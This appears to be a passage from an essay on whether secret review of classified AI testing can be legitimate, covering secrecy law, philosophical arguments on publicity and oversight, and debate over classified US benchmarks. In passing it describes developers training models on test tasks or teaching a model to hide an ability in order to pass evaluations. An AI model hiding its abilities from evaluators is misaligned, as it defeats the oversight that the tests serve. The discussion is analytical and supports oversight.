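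A victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described maintenance failures and contained little or nothing about the secret equipment. The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud, but lost in 2005. The appeals court thought officials in the early Cold War could reasonably have feared disclosing other details about the aircraft. Even if so, it's hard to see why a judge in the 1950s couldn't have read the report and given the widows the pages on maintenance.

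The hospital couldn't necessarily avoid the state secrets privilege by suing the company that built the model. In Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary that they said had arranged flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners. The government joined the case to claim the privilege, and an appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five before the company had answered the allegations.

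### Closed hearings in Britain

British courts can sometimes use secret evidence without showing it to the other party. In 1997, Parliament created a closed procedure for immigration cases involving national security, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended it to ordinary civil claims. If the hospital were in Leeds and sued over a classified British test, a judge could hear part of the case in private, without the hospital or its lawyers.

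A special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, would represent the hospital's interests there. The advocate can talk freely to the hospital before seeing the secret material. After seeing it, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the hospital, and the government can object. The hospital can still send the advocate information in writing. The advocate first argues that the government should disclose more of the material, then challenges whatever stays secret.

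A party can lose its case because of this restriction. Suppose the secret file contains an accusation that the hospital left an old maintenance account open. The hospital's engineer knows she closed the account a month before the attack, but she doesn't know about the accusation. The advocate has seen it but can't ask her about the account. The advocate could request permission to ask, but that might show the government's lawyers where the advocate thinks the government's case is weak.

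In Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3) (2009), the House of Lords limited how much the government can withhold from a person when it relies on secret evidence against him. The men in the case were under control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. Nine judges held unanimously that the government must tell such a person enough about the allegations for him to give his special advocate effective instructions. If it won't, it can't rely on the secret evidence, however strong that evidence seems. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because a European court ruling left him no choice. He thought the ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system.

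The AF rule would help a developer more than a reviewer. In 2010 the Court of Appeal applied it to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of the British financial market. But in Home Office v Tariq (2011), an immigration officer claimed discrimination after he lost his clearance following the arrest of two relatives in a terrorism investigation. The Supreme Court held by eight to one that the rule didn't apply, so an employment tribunal could hear his case without telling him the main points of the secret evidence. The judges distinguished his claim for damages from a case about a person's liberty. The hospital's claim would also be for money, so it probably couldn't rely on the AF rule either.

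Tariq still had a tribunal that could examine the secret reasons and a cleared lawyer who could argue against them, which an American in the reviewer's position usually can't get. But dozens of special advocates told the British government in 2011 that closed hearings were inherently unfair. Their criticism carries weight because they had seen what happened in the closed sessions and often had no independent expert to help them test the evidence. Lacking an expert would be especially damaging in an AI case, because few barristers could tell from a transcript whether a marking program had marked a wrong answer as correct.

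### Why judges defer, and the replies

Blackmun's point in Egan about prediction is the strongest reason for deference. A judge is no better placed than a security officer to guess whether someone will sell secrets in five years, and a wrong guess could do enormous damage. This reason is much weaker in disputes that don't require prediction. Judges routinely decide whether a notice arrived before a penalty or whether an official's story changed, and Lin's ruling rested largely on such facts.

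Judges also compare the harm each possible mistake would cause. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's label, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials later told the court that this kind of deference can itself weaken security. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* summarises their argument that the Pentagon chose the label first and found its reasons afterwards. They also warn that developers will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban. Many of them, including Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, served in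 Democratic administrations, so they aren't neutral. But unlike most judges, they know how officials normally prepare such a decision.

A third reason for keeping a secret file from a judge, the risk of leaks, is weak. American federal judges can see classified information without a clearance, and those on the surveillance court read it every week. Bank Mellat's case suggests that a judge who reads the secret file may also find that it adds little. In 2013 the British Supreme Court held a closed session at the government's request, found that the secret material made no difference, and ruled for the bank.

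Some of this deference is Congress's choice. Egan left room for Congress to provide otherwise, and in the 2018 Act Congress gave a right of appeal to companies that the government labels a supply chain risk. It has not given that right to a developer whose model the NSA designates, or to a reviewer whose clearance an agency withdraws after an unwelcome vote.

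## Can review that the public cannot see be legitimate?

Secret review can be legitimate if the public has openly agreed to the arrangement and can check some of what the reviewers do. The public has to take the rest on trust, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that trust can ever be reasonable.

### Kant's publicity principle

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed that a political action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it, which he called its maxim, is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its own. If the large state announced this principle, small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took this as a sign that the plan was unjust.

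According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), the publicity test requires officials to be able to state their principle openly, but they don't have to state it. Passing the test also doesn't prove that an action is right, because a despot can safely announce a cruel policy if nobody is strong enough to resist.

The result also depends on how specific the principle is. Police can't announce the date of a raid, because the suspects would hide, but they can announce that they sometimes carry out surprise raids. Similarly, the NSA couldn't publish the hacking tasks it will give a model next week, but it could announce that it uses secret tasks. If officials may make the principle as general as they like, almost any secret will pass.

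The philosopher David Luban suggested narrowing the publicity test so that a plan's failure under publicity counts against it only if people would have morally good reasons to defeat it. Publicity might let the mafia escape a police raid, but the mafia has no morally good reason to escape. Suppose instead that an agency's principle is that it may release an AI agent onto the open internet, with its filters off, whenever this would give a more realistic score. Hospitals would have good reason to object, since their systems would be at risk. A reviewer could apply Luban's test to any secret test plan by asking who would object if they knew about it, and whether they would be right.

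Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, disagreed with Kant's principle. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that it can be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, for instance because other people would copy it. He thought it best to keep this doctrine fairly secret too. An official could use his argument to defend one reckless test by saying that a single test will probably do no harm as long as nobody learns that such tests are acceptable. But officials at other agencies and companies can privately reason the same way, and then there will be many reckless tests.

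### Deciding openly what to keep secret

In *Secrets* (1983), the philosopher Sissela Bok did not treat secrecy as wrong in itself, since people need some control over what others know about them. But she expected people with power over others to justify their secrecy. She also thought that secrecy can damage the judgement of the people who practise it, because it shuts out criticism. This is a reason to review secret tests even if everyone involved is honest. A team that can't discuss its plan with outsiders may never be asked an obvious question, such as whether anyone has checked that the sandbox is offline.

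In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes a conflict within democracy. Citizens want some policies that work only in secret, but they can't hold officials to account for policies they can't see. He therefore argues that officials may sometimes keep a policy secret, but only if the decision to allow that secrecy was made openly.

Thompson and Amy Gutmann turned this idea into a criterion. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that its details are secret. Citizens can then decide in advance whether the policy is justified, and examine the details afterwards.

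The classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 partly meets this criterion, because the order openly states that the benchmarks are classified. But the White House has withheld the framework, and who approves a test is a matter of policy rather than a detail like the wording of a hacking task. The government also hasn't promised to let the public examine the details later.

It is also doubtful that citizens have agreed to this secrecy, because the President created the programme without a vote in Congress. In an earlier dispute about Edward Snowden's surveillance leaks, the law professor Steve Vladeck argued in Just Security's *Espionage Porn and Democratic Platitudes* that the oversight arrangements Congress had accepted in the 1970s had broken down. The political theorist Rahul Sagar replied that lawmakers, officials and judges of different parties had adapted those arrangements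 to new technology, and that a country can't hold a national debate after every technical breakthrough. Sagar's reply is reasonable for surveillance, but it does little to justify the AI programme's secrecy, because Congress has never approved an arrangement for classified AI testing that officials could adapt.

One could defend the programme by arguing that legitimate authority doesn't depend on the content of each decision. People normally have to obey a valid law even if they think it unwise. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, an essay that revisits Thompson's argument, connects secret uses of power with this feature of authority. If secret decisions share the feature, citizens might have to accept a decision they can't read, provided the right body made it. That could establish a reviewer's right to decide, but not the quality of the reviewer's decisions.

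Gutmann and Thompson's criterion is also hard to apply to secrets whose existence is itself sensitive. A review of Sagar's work in the Claremont Review of Books mentions his example of the "Canadian caper", in which Canada helped American diplomats escape from Iran. Any public hint of the plan could have got people killed. An AI agency might face a similar problem if it wanted to test a model that its spies had stolen from a foreign laboratory, since admitting to the test would reveal the theft. The government could still publish a general rule on when officials may refuse to confirm that a test exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there is no reason why such a rule should fail Kant's test, as long as the public can debate the permitted grounds and there are procedures to check how officials use them.

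### Sagar's dilemma

Sagar doubts that open rules or secret overseers can solve the problem. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), made an argument that he later developed in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). It can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A democracy may legitimately keep some information secret to protect itself.
2. Officials can use this secrecy to hide mistakes or wrongdoing, so somebody has to oversee them.
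3. The overseers have to see the secrets without revealing them, so they must also work in secret.
4. Citizens have good reason to trust overseers only if they can see how the overseers do their job.
5. Citizens therefore have no good reason to trust the people who oversee secrets.

Sagar accepts that secret overseers sometimes do their job well. His point is that citizens won't know when this is the case.

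Few people deny that a democracy may keep some secrets, and the marking rubric for a biological weapons test is a clear example. But Sagar is writing about intelligence that protects the state. A company that uses a non-disclosure agreement to keep a test secret can't claim that voters authorised the secrecy. A legislature could require the company to show its test plan to a reviewer without settling any question about state secrets.

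Officials can also misuse secrecy. Sagar adds that they usually decide for themselves how much harm a disclosure would do, which he compares to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. The NSA is in this position when it decides what the public may learn about its own benchmarks.

Overseers can apply published rules to secret cases, so the premise that they must work in secret is too broad. Congress could pass a rule that no AI agent may have open internet access while its filters are off, and a cleared reviewer could apply it to a classified plan. Sagar objects that insiders may be the only people who know whether a case falls under a rule, and that officials can set almost any rule aside by citing an emergency that they can't describe. His objection is strong against a rule that tests must be "proportionate", but weaker against one about internet access, because an engineer can check whether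 a machine is online without seeing any intelligence. If the rule allowed exceptions "where necessary", though, officials could again set it aside by citing an emergency that they can't describe.

Sagar (2013), in *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"*, a short piece about the book, gives three reasons to distrust a court or expert panel that settles disputes over classified information. He has in mind disputes between the President and Congress, but his reasons also bear on AI tests:

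- **Knowledge.** The panel would need deep political knowledge to tell whether a President was hiding wrongdoing or only protecting delicate diplomacy from a talkative member of Congress. This is a small problem for someone who reviews a test plan, because the main questions concern computers and volunteers.
- **Objectivity.** Someone who cares most about public participation will weigh the costs of disclosure differently from someone who cares most about security. AI reviewers would have a similar difficulty, since no formula can tell them how much risk to a hospital is acceptable for a more accurate score.
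- **Capture.** Politicians would want control of such a powerful panel, and its closed meetings would make it hard to see whether they had succeeded. This is the most worrying of his reasons, since a panel that could block the NSA's tests would be well worth controlling.

The premise about trust is the most doubtful. In Just Security's *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Sagar himself suggests other grounds for trusting people whose decisions we can't examine. We might think they are honourable, know that someone chose them carefully, or see that they have agreed with one another. None of these proves they are trustworthy, but people rely on similar evidence when they choose a surgeon. The public has better evidence about surgeons, though, because other doctors see their results and patients can complain, and secret review would need substitutes for both.

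### Rival overseers

One substitute for public scrutiny is to have several overseers with different interests. In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that technology companies, state and local governments and foreign allies can check secret federal action in ways that Congress and the courts often can't. They have expertise, and some of them control systems that the federal government needs, so officials have to persuade them. They can object without telling the public anything secret. But Deeks notes that their influence lasts only as long as the government needs their cooperation.

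An AI developer fits her description well as long as it is free to withhold its model. The developer would probably notice if officials handled its model carelessly, but it has much less reason to ask what the scientists have told their volunteers. An ally could be a better check on what volunteers are told, particularly if its own citizens or networks were at risk.

Adding overseers helps only if they don't all depend on the same information. Suppose three reviewers each miss one in five serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one fault in 125. But if they all rely on the same misleading briefing, they may all miss a fault about as often as one reviewer would.

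Allied governments may also help each other hide things. Sagar cites a 2006 Council of Europe committee report on the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners, which found that some European governments had knowingly colluded in the transfers and others had ignored them. He has a similar worry about legislatures, where overseers from the President's party may protect him and those from the other party may use secrets to embarrass him. An ally that wants access to classified AI test results might be reluctant to criticise how the Americans obtained them.

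### Delayed publication

Overseers might also behave better if they knew the public would eventually read their decisions. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that publishing a secret stops being harmful at some point, but the public always needs information to judge its officials. Luban makes a related argument that the best way to get officials to choose policies that pass Kant's test, meaning policies that could survive publicity, is to make it more likely that their policies will become public.

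Sagar's main objection is that nobody can predict when a secret will become harmless, so the executive ends up deciding. Officials may also destroy records before their release, as some did during the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. A new administration can release its opponents' secrets while withholding its allies'. In 2001, shortly before the release of Ronald Reagan's papers, President George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier presidents. Historians expected Reagan's papers to contain material about Iran-Contra and Bush's father.

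These problems are easier to manage for some AI tests than for diplomacy. A hacking task built around a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once the flaw has been widely fixed, so a government could set a date for publishing the test plan and the reviewers' reasons. Officials would then have to justify any further delay rather than justify release. A rubric on biological weapons might still be dangerous in 50 years and may never be safe to publish, but the government could still publish what the reviewers decided about consent and internet access in the same study.

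The prospect of publication can also make records less honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that civil servants who expect public requests for their documents may discuss awkward matters aloud instead of writing them down. A reviewer might do the same with her doubts about a test. Requiring written reasons for every approval would help, though a careful official can still leave out the most important doubt.

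More basically, delayed disclosure can't stop a bad test. If an agent damages a hospital this year, a frank report in 2036 won't help the patients. Sagar makes this point by paraphrasing Alexis de Tocqueville's view that democracies learn from their mistakes, but often too late.

### Leaks

Sagar concludes that democracies have mostly relied on leaks to newspapers to discover abuses of secrecy, including warrantless surveillance in the United States. He is uncomfortable with this because nobody elected the leakers or the reporters, and readers can't check an anonymous source. Legalising leaks would also authorise one official to reveal what another had lawfully classified. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

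Some critics complained that Sagar's book offered few remedies. Manosevitz calls this unfair in *Secrets and Leaks* (2014), a review for the CIA's journal. He thinks Sagar was being realistic, and that most proposals would make oversight worse or just add layers to it. That is a fair warning against adding a second secret panel to supervise the first. It applies less to published rules and fixed release dates, which give the public evidence about the existing reviewers.

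Leaks are an especially poor safeguard for AI tests. A test may last only a few days, so a leak will usually come too late to prevent harm. Only a handful of people may know the plan, so a leak may be easy to trace. It could also expose the test tasks along with the misconduct.

### What "independent" can mean

A reviewer who needs an agency's permission to see a classified plan the agency wrote is never completely independent of it, but she may still be independent in some respects.

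Independence of appointment depends on who chooses reviewers and who can remove them. The Energy Department's central boards for human research are weak in this respect, because the official who appoints their members also gives final approval to classified studies. Letting a scientific society choose the reviewer would be better, but it would achieve little if the agency could reject every nominee by refusing a clearance.

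Funding independence means that a reviewer can object without risking their income. It should also cover non-monetary support, such as the access to models that METR gets from AI companies.

A reviewer has independent judgement if she can reach her own conclusion from her own evidence. She needs enough expertise to recognise a bad answer, and access to files that nobody selected for her. Members of the Senate's intelligence committee had secure seats in 2006, but most of them learned about the government's warrantless wiretapping from the news. Shared habits can also limit the judgement of reviewers who have spent their careers in secret programmes.

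Independence of voice means that a reviewer can tell someone outside the agency when she disagrees. She could sometimes do this without revealing a secret, for example if she had the right to publish one sentence each year stating how many times the agency had overruled her. METR has more of this freedom at Anthropic than a cleared board member has at the Energy Department.

It's less clear whether the public should know how each reviewer voted. John Stuart Mill thought that even ordinary voters should usually vote openly, because voting is a public duty. Bentham preferred a secret ballot when voting openly would expose voters to pressure from private interests. In a classified review, the most likely source of pressure is the agency, which probably knows how everyone voted anyway. Hiding the votes from the public would therefore protect the agency more than the reviewer. A board could publish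 its totals without names, but if it had only one outside member and reported a single vote against, many readers would guess who had cast it.

Control over access can undermine all of these kinds of independence. When others proposed that lawyers should argue against the government before the secret surveillance court, Sagar asked who would monitor the security clearances of lawyers who proved "difficult". A different agency could decide on clearances, and a law could recognise review as a reason to see the file, but this would only partly solve the problem because the reviewer would still depend on the government as a whole. That dependence may be acceptable for a routine test whose managers are in a hurry, since other officials have no strong reason to protect them, but the arrangement is a poor safeguard for a test that the President personally wants.

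### The dispute over the classified benchmarks

Critics of the US programme come from different political camps but make similar complaints. Merve Hickok heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she objects that the order gives an intelligence agency great influence over AI without requiring unclassified summaries for Congress. She also objects that it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She worries that smaller developers, researchers and journalists won't know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently, and she doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

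Hickok adds that the order provides no way to get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. But a president can't cancel freedom-of-information law by executive order, so someone could still ask an agency such as CISA for the unclassified framework. The agency might well find a legal exemption that lets it refuse.

In August, the libertarian Cato Institute published a similar criticism, *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026). Londoño argues that the point of evaluating a model is to give the public a second opinion on whether the developer's safety claims are sound. If nobody outside can see the criteria or the results, people may suspect that a company passed or failed because of its political connections. He also asks whether a developer would still be liable for a false safety claim after the government had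 cleared its model.

A secret test can be useful even if it does nothing for public trust. If the NSA finds that a model can break into hospital networks, the agency can warn the hospitals' suppliers and the developer can strengthen its filters. Londoño therefore goes too far in concluding that a framework like this is worse than none, but he is right that the public can't treat an unexplained approval as evidence that a model is safe.

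Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* adds that the order doesn't require outside red-teaming or a way to challenge a designation. The order also doesn't say how officials will decide which "trusted partners" get early access. Like the Federation of American Scientists, all three critics focus mainly on how officials judge models, not on whether a test might harm a bystander.

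There are two good arguments for secrecy. The first is that developers who have seen a test can prepare for it by training a model on the tasks or teaching it to hide an ability. Hickok compares AI testing unfavourably with vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria. But car makers have cheated on published tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. After the fraud became public in 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency kept its emissions limits public and added tests that it didn't describe to manufacturers in advance.

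The second argument, which Hickok acknowledges, is that published benchmarks could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. If every task involved web servers and none involved phones, an attacker might concentrate on phones.

Both arguments apply mainly to the tasks and to knowledge about threats. Londoño and Biometric Update accept that officials may keep some details secret, so the disagreement is about how far secrecy should extend. The table gives one way to divide the material.

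| Material | Best reason for secrecy | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Developers could train on them, and attackers could find gaps | The general skills they cover; old tasks once they are harmless |
| Threat knowledge | It could expose intelligence sources or help attackers | The general kind of attacker that testers have in mind |
| Exact pass mark | A developer could make a model score just below it | The standard in words, such as "can break into a well-defended network without human help" |
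| Names of reviewers | Foreign spies could target them | Who they are, who appointed them and their financial ties |
| Criteria for approving a test | None that applies to general safety rules | The full criteria |
| Number of refusals | If there are very few tests, a total could hint at a particular one | Yearly totals, combined across agencies if necessary |

If reviewers' names were secret, the public couldn't discover that a reviewer owned shares in the company whose model she was helping to test. Publishing the names involves some risk, but the surveillance court already publishes the names of its outside advisers. A government could protect reviewers by giving them secure places to work and never letting them take files home.

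Officials may resist publishing even a yearly total. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told Congress that disclosing a single figure for the intelligence budget would immediately start a debate about what it included and why it had changed. He expected that debate to lead quickly to the details of the agencies' work. The United States has published a total for its national intelligence budget every year since 2007 and still keeps most of the details classified.
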